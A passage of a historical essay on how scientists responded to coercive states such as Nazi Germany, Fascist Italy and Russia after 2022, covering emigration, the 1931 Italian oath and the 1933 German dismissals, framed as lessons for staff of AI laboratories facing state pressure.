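# How Scientists Responded to Coercive States, and What Their Record Suggests for AI Laboratories

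## The historical cases and how to read them

Since the 1920s, many governments have depended on scientists for weapons and industry while dismissing some of them and demanding oaths of others. When that was not enough, they withheld passports or made arrests. The best-known cases are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but democracies have used some of the same methods, including the United States in the early Cold War. Scientists in different countries responded in similar ways. Some emigrated, some openly refused, some accommodated the state, some complied and, if later testimony is right, some quietly sabotaged the work. Whether any of these responses changed what the state obtained from its scientists now matters to people working in artificial intelligence (AI) as well as to historians. Since 2025, the governments of the United States and China have put pressure on the companies that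 build the most capable AI, and the people who work there face some of the same choices.

A *coercive state* is any government that uses dismissal, arrest, travel bans, loss of livelihood or similar threats to make researchers serve it or keep silent. A democracy can also act this way in a particular case.

### Why states need researchers and cannot command discovery

A government cannot order a chemist to have an idea the way it can order a factory to make more shells. The classic argument for this comes from Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi, a chemist who had left Berlin in 1933, compared scientists to people putting together a large jigsaw puzzle within sight of one another. Each watches which pieces the others fit and looks for the next piece that can then be added. Polanyi argued that if one person directed all the helpers, together they would achieve no more than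 that person could alone, because they would stop acting on what they can see for themselves. Fehér, writing on Polanyi's thought, quotes his conclusion: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi's argument is too strong as it stands. The American government ran the Manhattan Project from the top and had an atomic bomb within about three years. His argument works best for questions nobody has answered yet. Once physicists had discovered fission, a state could set a target and organise thousands of people to reach it.

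The state needed the scientists as well as their papers. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, separate explicit knowledge, which someone can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. They recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A state in this position has to keep at least some researchers at work and moderately willing, and its officials often cannot tell whether a slow result comes from a hard problem or a reluctant physicist. Scientists have drawn much of their bargaining power from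 this.

Rulers who despise intellectuals also need scientists. In a 2025 review of *Talar und Hakenkreuz*, Michael Grüttner's history of the universities under Nazism, Hachtmann notes that leading Nazis had no use for professors who commented on their politics but were intensely interested in research that would help them fight a war.

Governments may depend less on scientists' cooperation for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. An *AI laboratory* is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. Its most valuable possession is a set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a government that took them would have a working system whether or not the staff agreed. Taking the files at Los Alamos would not have given a government a working bomb. The government would still need researchers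 to build the next AI model, at least until AI can do that work alone.

A government can also take over the laboratory itself. *Nationalization* means that the state takes ownership or full operating control of a company. In *soft nationalization*, the owner stays the same while the state's control grows through contracts, licences, security rules and threats. *State capture of a laboratory* means that a ruling group that escapes normal legal limits turns the laboratory to its own purposes. Political scientists usually use "state capture" for the reverse, when private interests take over a government. A laboratory can be captured while it is still privately owned, and a nationalized laboratory is not captured if it answers to courts and a parliament.

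### The five responses and Hirschman's scheme

The economist Albert Hirschman devised a vocabulary for reactions of this kind that political scientists still use. *Hirschman's Choice* (Adelman 2014) recounts how he left Berlin as a young socialist on 2 April 1933, five days before turning eighteen, and mentions that he was later hounded in the McCarthy-era purges of the American civil service. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes them more likely to try voice before leaving. Hirschman thought that easy exit weakens voice. Leaving is usually easier than protesting, needs no coordination, and takes away the people best able to speak. East Germany in 1989 was an exception, which Hirschman examined in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic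 Republic* (1993). Mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought down the regime there.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that this combines two separate decisions, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep silent. Brito Vieira takes up his point for authoritarian states in *The Great Wall of Silence* (2020). Barry's correction allows for people who speak out when they leave and people who stay and say nothing, and it fits the five responses of scientists fairly well.

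| Response | Meaning | Leave or stay | Speak or keep silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Leaving the country, whether driven out or by choice | Leave | Either |
| Open refusal | Declining a demand publicly or to the authority's face, including resignation in protest | Either | Speak |
| Accommodation | Serving the state with reservations in exchange for protection or freedom inside one's own field | Stay | Speak, within permitted channels |
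| Compliance | Doing what the state asks without bargaining, from fear, ambition or agreement | Stay | Keep silent or voice support |
| Quiet sabotage | Secretly slowing, spoiling or withholding work while appearing to cooperate | Stay | Keep silent |

Accommodation differs from plain loyalty, though the two are easily confused. Brito Vieira distinguishes voice that asks a regime to work better from voice that threatens it, and observes that authoritarian governments often encourage the milder kind because it gives them information. An accommodating scientist uses only this milder kind, pleading for a laboratory, a theory or a colleague by arguing that the state will benefit.

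Compliance is harder to interpret, since people can stay silent out of fear, resignation or agreement. Where silence looks suspicious, they voice support they do not feel.

Neither version of the scheme has a separate category for sabotage. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) add one in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, and treat loyalty as the absence of exit, voice and sabotage. They borrow a distinction between sabotage proper, which produces bad output, and "dissent shirking", which means not working because one opposes the policy. But they count both as sabotage, because not carrying out a policy can wreck it. A physicist can likewise wreck a laboratory's project by never mentioning a promising shortcut, without spoiling anything an inspector could find.

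Schuster and colleagues also surveyed some 1,700 Brazilian federal officials in 2017, under a president widely thought corrupt. Those most motivated by public service were more likely to favour protest and sabotage against policies they thought harmful, and to want to leave. If they do leave, the government can act more freely. The officials were answering a questionnaire in a democracy, and none risked a prison camp. Schuster and colleagues warn that officials who sabotage a policy may only be replacing elected politicians' values with their own, and so may damage democracy while believing they are defending it.

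### The levers and the main episodes

The most direct way for a state to coerce scholars is to dismiss them. Hermann Heller, a public lawyer at Frankfurt, lost his professorship on 13 April 1933, according to a Manchester Guardian Weekly list relayed in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Men of Learning, Jews and Non-jews, Fired by Nazis* (1933). A *loyalty oath*, a declaration of political allegiance that an employer demands as a condition of work, forces everyone to choose at once. Italy's Fascist government demanded one from its professors in 1931. A state can also withdraw a researcher's *security clearance*, the government permission to see secret information that is required for secret work. The United States did this in 1954 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos.

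Funding is a gentler means of pressure. Hachtmann notes that under the Nazis, public research funds went to institutes outside the universities, such as Hermann Göring's aviation laboratories, while university institutes often had to manage on a few thousand marks. *Exit control* means any rule or practice that stops researchers from leaving, such as a passport seizure or a required permit. In 1934 the Soviet authorities refused to let the physicist Pyotr Kapitza return to Cambridge from a visit home. The last means is arrest, which the Soviet police used against the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940. He died in prison in 1943.

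| Episode | Dates | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 | Demanded an oath from professors in 1931 and expelled Jewish scholars under the racial laws of 1938 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Removed about a fifth of university teachers and paid well for research useful in war |
| Occupied Netherlands | 1940–1945 | The occupiers removed Jewish professors in 1940 and demanded a loyalty declaration from students in 1943 |
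| Occupied Norway | 1940–1945 | The occupiers arrested teachers who rejected a Nazi-run union in 1942 and closed the University of Oslo in 1943 |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | The Communist Party controlled degrees, promotion and publishing, suppressed genetics by 1948 and put imprisoned engineers to work on weapons |
| United States | 1940s and 1950s | Imposed wartime secrecy on atomic research, then loyalty oaths and clearance hearings |
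| Mao's China | 1949–1976 | Persecuted intellectuals in campaigns from 1957 and again from 1966, with partial protection for weapons scientists |
| Saddam Hussein's Iraq | 1979–2003 | Jailed leading nuclear scientists and pressed them to work on a bomb |
| Turkey | From 2016 | Dismissed thousands of academics by emergency decree after a failed coup and cancelled passports |
| Russia | From 2022 | Made it a crime to "discredit" the army and tried hypersonics researchers for treason |

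The severity of coercion varied greatly across these cases. Andrews, a historian of Soviet science, points out that Western governments also extended their control over research during the Second World War and the Cold War, mainly over expensive research. But an American physicist who lost a security clearance could usually find other work, while Vavilov died in prison. A response's success under mild pressure may be weak evidence that it would work under harsh pressure.

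### The German law of 7 April 1933

The figures are best for Nazi Germany, because historians of the period have counted people one by one. Existing law gave Hitler's new government no suitable means of carrying out the dismissals it wanted. Less than ten weeks after he took office, the government issued a law that allowed dismissal "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (*Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*, translation in German History in Documents and Images).

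The third section of Germany's April 1933 civil service law retired officials of "non-Aryan descent". A regulation issued four days later, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*, set the threshold at one Jewish parent or grandparent. The fourth section covered anyone whose past politics did not guarantee unreserved support for the state. At the universities, this meant chiefly Social Democrats, left-liberals and members of the Catholic Centre Party, according to Grüttner and Kinas in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (2007). The sixth section let ministries retire people to simplify administration, and they used it against people the other sections did not cover. Nobody could appeal, and people removed on racial or political grounds got no pension if they had served less than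 ten years. In May, another regulation extended the law to university teachers who were not civil servants, including those on temporary teaching contracts.

According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, President Paul von Hindenburg insisted on exemptions for non-Aryan officials who had held their posts since before August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the First World War. Grüttner and Kinas list a fourth, smaller group of people who had qualified for a permanent post by August 1914 and had since done outstanding work. The museum dates the end of these exemptions loosely to the period after Hindenburg's death in August 1934. They ended legally with the Reich Citizenship Law of September 1935, whose first regulation, issued in November, forced the remaining Jewish officials to retire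 at the end of 31 December. That regulation normally counted only people with three or four Jewish grandparents as Jewish, so it was narrower than the 1933 rule. In 1937 the ministries targeted officials with Jewish spouses.

Some scientists who faced dismissal kept their posts because someone powerful wanted them. Friedrich Tobler, a botanist in Dresden, had a Jewish wife, but was also a conservative nationalist, a Swiss citizen and an authority on industrial fibres. The Foreign Office, Göring's Four-Year Plan office and the armed forces all supported him, and the education ministry kept him on. The Nazi governor of Saxony kept demanding Tobler's removal for years and finally ordered it on his own authority on 8 March 1945, two months before the Red Army reached Dresden.

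It is safe to say that the purge removed about a fifth of academic staff. For a long time, estimates ranged from about 15 to 39 per cent, and the highest, from 1956, counted deaths and ordinary retirements as emigration. Grüttner and Kinas used files and published lists from 15 of the 23 universities and found 901 dismissals among 4,358 teachers, or 20.7 per cent. Their count includes people who resigned under pressure or left before an inevitable dismissal. Because the other eight universities had mostly been less affected, they put the national figure at 18.6 per cent, or 19.3 per cent including those who left voluntarily. Hachtmann reports a newer total from Grüttner of 1,199 dismissals.

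Of the 901, 645 lost their posts because the regime classed them as Jews or "non-Aryans", and another 79 because it classed their spouses that way. Most of the other 177 were political and religious opponents. Although just over 80 per cent were dismissed on antisemitic grounds, *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* (Grüttner, 2022) finds that less than a third of those dismissed belonged to the Jewish community.

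Losses ranged from 4 per cent at Tübingen to 36.5 per cent at Frankfurt. Tübingen lost few Jewish teachers because it had hired almost none, so its low figure is not evidence of courage.

Hirschman's scheme assumes that people choose, but most of these people were forced out of their posts. Only 29 teachers at the 15 universities, or 0.7 per cent, gave up their positions for political reasons when they could have stayed. The exodus from Germany is therefore a poor measure of scientists' readiness to leave a bad government, because it consisted mostly of people who had been expelled.

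### Problems with the evidence

Scientists gave much of their testimony about their own conduct afterwards, when they had something to excuse. Adelman warns that biographers are vulnerable to their subjects' later explanations, and the risk is greater when a career or reputation depended on the answer, as it did for many Germans after 1945. Documents from the time are not necessarily more reliable. In August 1933 the Hamburg jurist Rudolf Laun wrote to the authorities that he had joined the Social Democrats to reconcile the party with nationalism. He kept his post, but we cannot tell from the letter whether his explanation was true.

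Fame also distorts the record. Grüttner and Kinas complain that research has concentrated on emigrants, some of whom had distinguished second careers, and that historians know little about the dismissed teachers who never left, more than a third of the total. De Gruyter Brill's *Vertreibungen aus den deutschen Universitäten im Nationalsozialismus* (2024), a database with short biographies of 1,300 people from all 23 universities, partly corrects this. The most junior researchers are still largely missing. Grüttner and Kinas had to leave out assistants without a formal licence to teach, because many of them seem never to have had a personnel file. Teller was an auxiliary assistant at Göttingen until 1933, and we know this only because of his later career. This gap makes the record harder to apply to AI laboratories, where people unknown to the public do much of the work.

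Successful secrecy is the hardest problem because it leaves no evidence. Gerhard Lassar, a Hamburg jurist whom the university had dismissed in 1933, died by suicide in 1936. A doctor who was a family friend recorded the death as food poisoning because Lassar's widow feared losing the pension. Grüttner and Kinas learned the truth by chance, from another family friend, more than fifty years later. A physicist who deliberately made a weapons project fail would have had even stronger reasons to hide it, and one who had simply failed could claim after the war that he had done so on purpose. The surviving evidence therefore omits some real sabotage and includes some that never happened, and nobody can say which error is larger.

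## Emigration: who could leave and what their leaving did

Few of the scientists who left Nazi Germany did so on principle. The historian Ute Deichmann surveyed the country's chemists and biologists and found that 25 per cent of the chemists and 13 per cent of the biologists had emigrated or lost their posts. Nearly all those who left had Jewish ancestry. Deichmann told a 1997 seminar, as reported in the Minnesota Daily, that only a handful resigned in protest or left for purely political reasons. Deichmann's *The expulsion of jewish chemists and biochemists from academia in Nazi Germany* (1999) reports that nobody reacted publicly to the dismissals, although liberal professors, including some prominent chemists, had opposed anti-Jewish campaigns at the universities in the nineteenth century.

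Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, was an exception because he was not Jewish and left Germany out of disgust at Nazi policy. But he later accepted a post in Austria and sent Hitler a flattering letter, then reconsidered and fled a second time, as Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) recounts.

Most of the others were forced out of their posts, but they still had to decide whether to leave Germany and find a country that would admit them.

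### Who got out of Germany

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on this. It compiles a census of all 1,370 academics of Jewish origin, as the 1933 law defined it, whom the Nazis dismissed, and traces 1,327 of them year by year through shipping lists, naturalisation records, obituaries and similar sources. By January 1939, 74 per cent had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81 per cent, compared with 31 and 51 per cent of German Jews in general.

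Becker and colleagues also report that 94 per cent of these academics escaped the Holocaust. This figure is higher than the emigration rate because it includes people who died in Germany of other causes and a few who survived there. Of the remaining 6 per cent, a few survived the camps, and the Nazis murdered the rest or drove them to their deaths.

Personal contacts helped people to leave. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and moved on to New York University. Dozens of former colleagues wrote to him for help. He found the younger mathematician Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Becker and colleagues studied how much such contacts mattered in general. They counted an academic's ties as the Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and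 1933, and they classed anyone who had left by January 1935 as an early emigrant.

Comparing people with many ties to people with few would be misleading, because a physicist whom several departments had wanted to hire would have had more ties and would also have found a foreign post more easily. The economists avoided this problem by using the 1933 law's exemptions, which mostly protected front-line veterans until late 1935. Academics who were dismissed immediately were much more likely to emigrate early. An academic whose colleagues had served behind the lines in the First World War therefore knew more early emigrants, for reasons unrelated to their own talent or wish to leave.

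Becker et al. first used the number of a person's colleagues who lost their posts in 1933 or 1934 to predict how many emigrated early. Each additional dismissal predicted about 0.6 more early emigrants. They then used only the predicted number to explain whether the person got out. They also held constant the cities and subjects in which each person had worked, so the remaining differences came from people changing jobs at different times. For example, Stefan Cohn-Vossen moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early. Mathematicians who were at Göttingen before he moved had a useful contact that later arrivals lacked.

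Having ten more ties to early emigrants made an academic 5 percentage points more likely to leave by 1939. The average academic had 11.21 such ties, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 14.04. An increase of one standard deviation therefore raised the chance of leaving by about 7 percentage points. The effect was much the same in 1945.

That effect is modest, given that 74 per cent got out by 1939 anyway, and about as large as the effect of having worked abroad before 1933. But ties made almost no difference for people who had left by January 1935. Of those still in Germany then, fewer than half got out by 1939, and ten more ties raised their chances by nearly 14 percentage points. Becker and colleagues are more cautious about this second estimate, because staying until 1935 was partly a person's own choice.

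The economists argue that people with many dismissed colleagues were not simply frightened into leaving, because newspapers reported the dismissals almost daily and everyone knew of the danger. Their other results also fit the idea that contacts vouched for people. Colleagues a person still worked with in 1933 helped about twice as much as colleagues from a few years before. Ten more ties raised the chance of leaving by 14.8 percentage points in the humanities and social sciences, but by only 3.5 points in the natural sciences and medicine. Foreign universities subscribed to German scientific journals and could judge a chemist's work for themselves, but they had to rely more on personal contacts to judge a German historian.

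### The rescue organisations and the people they turned away

Refugee scholars also needed salaries. In April 1933 the British economist William Beveridge founded the Academic Assistance Council, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford as its first president. The council, later renamed the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, helped more than 2,500 scholars flee to Britain, according to Physics Today. It worked with an association of refugees that the neuropathologist Philipp Schwartz had set up in 1933. In 1936 the association compiled a *List of Displaced German Scholars*, which gave the field, career and current position of nearly 1,800 people. Many entries, especially for younger scientists, ended in "Unpl", for unplaced. The association circulated the list discreetly because some of the people on it were still in Germany.

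The main American body was the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars, which gave universities grants to employ refugees. About 6,000 people appealed to it and 335, less than 6%, received help, according to the New York Public Library, which holds its records. The committee's files on applicants contain recommendations from colleagues, interview reports, and American academic officials' opinions of their teaching and personality, so an applicant whom nobody in America knew was at an obvious disadvantage.

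The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy, was another possible but unreliable source of money. The American Academy for Jewish Research (AAJR) asked the foundation to support a fellowship for a scholar named Kisch. When that request failed, the academy tried the Emergency Committee, according to AAJR's *Partnership with the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*.

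Laurel Leff, a professor of journalism who has studied the scholars American universities would not hire, writes that the universities wanted refugees who were "world-class and well connected", neither too old nor too young, politically moderate and, above all, "not too Jewish" (quoted in The Jewish Chronicle). American law let professors enter outside the normal immigration quotas, with no fixed limit on their number, but only 944 received such visas between 1933 and 1941, by Leff's count in The Nation's *WWII’s Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*. Smithsonian Magazine names four women scientists with doctorates whom the Emergency Committee refused, including the Hungarian nuclear chemist Elizabeth Rona.

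A scientist's field also affected where they could find work. Deichmann found that American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists, who got senior posts in Turkey, Palestine and Egypt. Istanbul University took in 51 of the academics in Becker and colleagues' census, more than any other university except Cambridge.

### What Germany lost and what its rivals gained

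*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) found that the dismissals did German science more lasting damage than Allied bombing did. Losing 10 per cent of its researchers reduced a science department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

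The comparison is possible because the purge hit departments unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. An earlier draft, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), covers physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria in more detail, from 1926 to 1980. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

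The draft estimates that the dismissals led to a total loss of 9,576 papers in leading journals, about a third of the affected departments' output, while bombing led to a loss of 1,028, or 5.7 per cent. The dismissed scientists' own papers account for only 1,181 of the 9,576. Much of the remaining loss occurred because the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards. Good scientists attract other good scientists, so losing a top researcher did far more harm than losing an average one. The regime had dismissed many top researchers. In physics, it dismissed 15 per cent of scientists, whose papers had drawn 64 per cent of the field's citations.

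These losses were spread over almost half a century, so a government that wanted weapons within a few years would have felt only some of them. Deichmann also found that only one field of chemical research, molecular beams, left Germany altogether. In the other fields, enough people remained to continue the research, though their work was often less distinguished.

Other countries gained from the emigrants. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigré chemists' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. An earlier version, *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), explains that this may be too low because Britain had first pick of the refugees and American prejudice kept some of them out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example,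 rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and got a rise of 71 per cent. Most of the increase came from Americans new to these fields, and established inventors did not become more productive.

Both estimates depend on a small group. Of 93 dismissed chemists, 26 worked in the United States, and only 13 of those took out American patents. The effect also shrinks noticeably when the economists allow for trends that had begun in each field before 1933.

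Patents are a poor measure of the émigrés' work in physics, much of which was secret. Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Bethe worked on the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, but by expelling scientists it had helped an enemy build the most powerful weapon of the war.

Immigration does not always raise a host country's output so clearly. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, cited by Moser and colleagues, found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because the two groups were competing for the same journal space.

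### When the state closes the exit

The German exodus was possible only because the Nazi government did not formally ban emigration during the 1930s, though it used a "flight tax" to confiscate the assets of Jews who left. By October 1941 it had forbidden Jews to emigrate and had begun systematic deportations to the death camps.

The Soviet Union usually stopped its scientists from leaving, as it had stopped Kapitza. Citizens needed a permit to leave, and from the late 1960s the authorities turned down many Jewish applicants, who became known as *refuseniks*. Officials often gave past access to secrets as the reason, which made leaving especially hard for physicists and engineers. Researchers who applied usually lost their jobs, so those who were refused could spend years without a laboratory or a visa. Some refuseniks held scientific seminars in their flats, where visiting foreign colleagues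 spoke.

Other foreign scientists boycotted Soviet conferences and exchanges, particularly after the authorities jailed one physicist, Yuri Orlov, and banished another, Andrei Sakharov, to the city of Gorky. It is hard to show that the boycotts got many people out, since Jewish emigration fell steeply after 1979, when the boycotts were gathering strength, and recovered only under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s. The publicity may have protected some individuals from worse treatment.

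Turkey's decrees after 2016 cancelled the passports of the scientists they dismissed. A physicist who lost a post in Berlin in 1933 could take one in Cambridge, but a Turkish physicist named in a decree could not legally travel to a job abroad.

Democracies also restrict who can leave in wartime. Since 2022 Ukraine has barred most men from leaving because it needs soldiers. T-invariant's *Academic Freedom Under the Pressure of War and Authoritarianism* reports that, as a result, fewer than a fifth of Ukraine's scholars can attend events abroad, and three-quarters of those who do are women.

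A state can also make leaving harder without closing the border. T-invariant reports that since 2025 Russian scholars have had to tell the security service, the FSB, about every foreigner in their research projects. If contacts abroad matter as much as Becker and colleagues found, a rule that discourages them will eventually prevent some scholars from leaving.

To get out, a scientist usually needed an early start, contacts abroad, a skill that foreigners could use and a country willing to admit them. Having most of these was sometimes not enough. The Nazis deported Robert Liefmann, an economist from Freiburg, to a camp in southern France in October 1940. He fell ill and died there when he was about to take up a post at New York University. The quantum chemist Hans Hellmann left Germany early and found work in the Soviet Union, which executed him four years later in Stalin's Great Purge.

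### Departures from Russia since 2022

Mironenko reports in *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* that most Russians who left after the invasion of Ukraine did so because they opposed the government and the war or feared conscription. They are therefore better evidence than the Germans of 1933 for how many people will leave by choice.

The best estimate is that Russia had lost 2 to 2.5 per cent of its researchers by the end of 2024. Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, used the countries that researchers listed on their papers and found a net loss of about 0.8 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Physics, computer science and mathematics were among the fields that lost most. T-invariant estimates a total loss of roughly 2 per cent, extrapolating from at least 2,500 departures in 2022 and 2023.

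The independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe also found that at least 2,500 scholars had left Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, using data from ORCID, an international register of researchers. The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024) reports that about 1,600 of them had moved to a foreign institution, while 900 had dropped their Russian affiliation and listed another country of residence.

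A loss of 0.8 per cent a year is close to the worst Russia had seen in recent decades. Net emigration of researchers peaked at almost 0.9 per cent in 2000 and had since fallen to around zero, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited* (2021).

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) gives much larger numbers, but they are harder to interpret. More than 5,500 scholars who had left Russia published abroad in 2023, and the number publishing from inside Russia fell by over 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. Ding defines a departed scholar as one who has listed no Russian institution on any paper since 2014. Taken literally, that would leave out most of the people who fled because of the 2022 invasion. The fall of 60,000 also includes people who stayed but published nothing in those years.

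Programmers left at a higher rate. *Code running out* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023) reported that Russia's minister of digital development, Maxut Shadayev, said 100,000 IT specialists, or 10 per cent of the total, had gone. Independent data give a roughly similar figure. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) rechecked the profiles of 15,543 Russian developers who had been active on the code-sharing site GitHub a year before the invasion. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers in ten other countries in the region. Another 13.2 per cent had removed or obscured their location. If all of those had left too, Russia had lost about a quarter of the group, but many may have stayed and hidden their location from the authorities. The developers who left had written more code and worked with more people than those who stayed.

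Estimates of how many came back vary widely. In April 2024 the Russian government said that two-thirds of the tech workers who had left had returned (*Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says*, The Moscow Times, 2024). Carnegie Politika (2024) cites studies of Russian emigrants in general that range from 15 to 45 per cent, and warns that the numbers may be unreliable. Mironenko reports that the OutRush project surveyed 8,500 emigrants, 43 per cent of them tech workers, and found that only 8 per cent had gone home between the summer of 2023 and 2024. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, since the OutRush sample would not have included anyone who left in a panic in 2022 and returned within months. But the government is an interested party, and its figure is well above all the others.

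### What leaving could not do

Some people who left the country continued to serve the state. Shadayev said 80 per cent of the departed IT specialists were still working for the Russian market from abroad. He had reason to play down the loss, but programmers can work remotely in a way that a laboratory chemist in 1933 could not.

Many emigrants also gained safety but ended up with less interesting work. *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* (2026), by Balabanova and Lazenkova, draws on 21 interviews and a survey of 316 people to study IT specialists who left Russia, stayed or returned. Those who had left felt safer, but more of them said their work had become simpler, and they missed family and friends most. Family and friends were also the main reason others had stayed. The stayers were more satisfied with their lives overall, though their work had become harder and more stressful.

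Emigrants also lost most of their influence at home, which illustrates Hirschman's point that exit weakens voice. The political scientist Evgeny Roshchin was head of a school at a state academy in St Petersburg when its leaders signed a statement supporting the invasion of Ukraine. He voted against it, resigned and went to Princeton. In *Exile as the Cost of Academic Freedom* (2025), he writes that he wanted to keep speaking openly about public affairs. But most exiled Russian scholars are on temporary fellowships, and writing articles for Russian readers does little to help them get a permanent job abroad. Roshchin expects that many will have to give up either that writing or their profession, and that people in Russia will hear less and less from them.

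The German émigrés had little say in rebuilding their old universities even after the regime fell. Deichmann found that few of the chemists were asked to return after 1945.

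## Open refusal, alone and together

Researchers who openly refused a state's demands usually lost their posts, and the state usually found someone else to do the work. The main exceptions came when most of a profession refused together.

### The Italian oath of 1931

In the autumn of 1931 Italy's Fascist government ordered all university professors to swear loyalty to the king and the Fascist regime, and to train citizens devoted to country and regime. A milder oath of 1926 had mentioned only the king and the country. Goodstein (2018), in *To Sign or Not to Sign*, reports that twelve of 1,250 professors refused. All twelve left their posts, including the mathematician Vito Volterra, long the spokesman of Italian science, and the chemist Giorgio Errera.

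Their reasons varied. Ernesto Buonaiuti, an excommunicated priest who taught the history of Christianity, refused on religious grounds, according to Margotti's *Non giurate affatto* ("Swear not at all", 2021). Fabio Luzzatto, a republican who taught agricultural law, thought it would be a lie to swear to something he did not believe, his biographer Pomante recounts in *Sarebbe una menzogna giurare quello in cui non si crede*.

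The figure of twelve came from the government and is probably too low. Scarantino's *Gli undici erano decine* ("The eleven were dozens") points out that some professors avoided the oath by retiring early or pleading ill health, and that the universities recorded these departures as routine. A list by the historian Renzo De Felice has nineteen names, among them the economist Piero Sraffa and the physicist Giuseppe Vicentini. The former prime minister Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, whom Time's *Italy* put at the head of the twelve, had asked to retire before anyone told him to take the oath. Even so, about 99 per cent signed, according to Signori's *La svolta del 1931 negli atenei italiani* (2021).

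Older men lost less by refusing. Most of those who refused were close to retirement and kept their pensions, despite rumours that they would lose them. Edoardo Ruffini Avondo, a younger jurist, lost his job and had to start again as a lawyer in the church courts. Mario Rotondi, who taught law at Pavia and was about thirty, avoided the choice because he was hired by the Catholic University, whose staff did not have to take the oath.

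The anatomist Giuseppe Levi called the oath "an intolerable humiliation" but signed it. He and the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita had spent weeks looking for a wording that would let them swear while privately disagreeing. Levi went to see the education minister, who assured him that he would keep his freedom of thought. Goodstein reports that the government was ready to take Levi's passport, that his family needed his salary, and that he did not want to abandon his students. They applauded when he explained his decision. He told Levi-Civita that if fifty more colleagues had protested as the two of them had, the law would have failed.

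He may have been right, because the government had few Fascist scholars good enough to take over the chairs. Signori cites a Fascist journalist's 1928 estimate that only 2 per cent of professors were Fascists. In 1931 the head of the Fascist student organisation admitted to Mussolini that anti-Fascist professors were hardly ever the worst, and that some of their replacements had done badly.

But people the professors respected advised them to sign. The Communist Party and the Catholic Church wanted opponents of the regime to stay in the universities. So did the philosopher Benedetto Croce, whose anti-Fascist manifesto more than a hundred professors had signed in 1925.

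The government then extended the oath to junior lecturers and made party membership a condition of new university posts. Scarantino argues that these later measures did much more damage to Italian research than the 1931 decree, because they drove out younger people whose names nobody recorded. The critic Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, who refused the oath from the United States, later wrote that Germany and several American states had copied it. The University of California imposed an anti-Communist oath in 1949.

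### Franck, Haber and Mittwoch

The German law of April 1933 exempted the physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Göttingen, because he was a wounded veteran. He resigned anyway and published his reasons. According to The Forward's *The Man Who Out-Sainted Einstein*, Franck told a friend who had resigned quietly that he had resigned publicly so that young Jews would not feel that everyone had abandoned them.

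On 24 April, forty-two Göttingen lecturers condemned Franck's resignation as "tantamount to an act of sabotage" in a statement that an anthology of documents prints as *Professor Franck's resignation* (Göttingen university lecturers, 1996). JTA's *Gottingen Professors Score Franck Resignation Demand Expulsion of All Jews* described the statement at the time as an unsigned letter and reported that it also asked the government to expel Jews faster. Franck's students sent him a message of solidarity but did not dare to sign it.

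Franck himself found work quickly. Johns Hopkins University invited him to Baltimore within about two months, according to JTA's *Johns Hopkins Invites Prof Franck to Baltimore*. In 1945 he led a protest by Manhattan Project scientists against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning.

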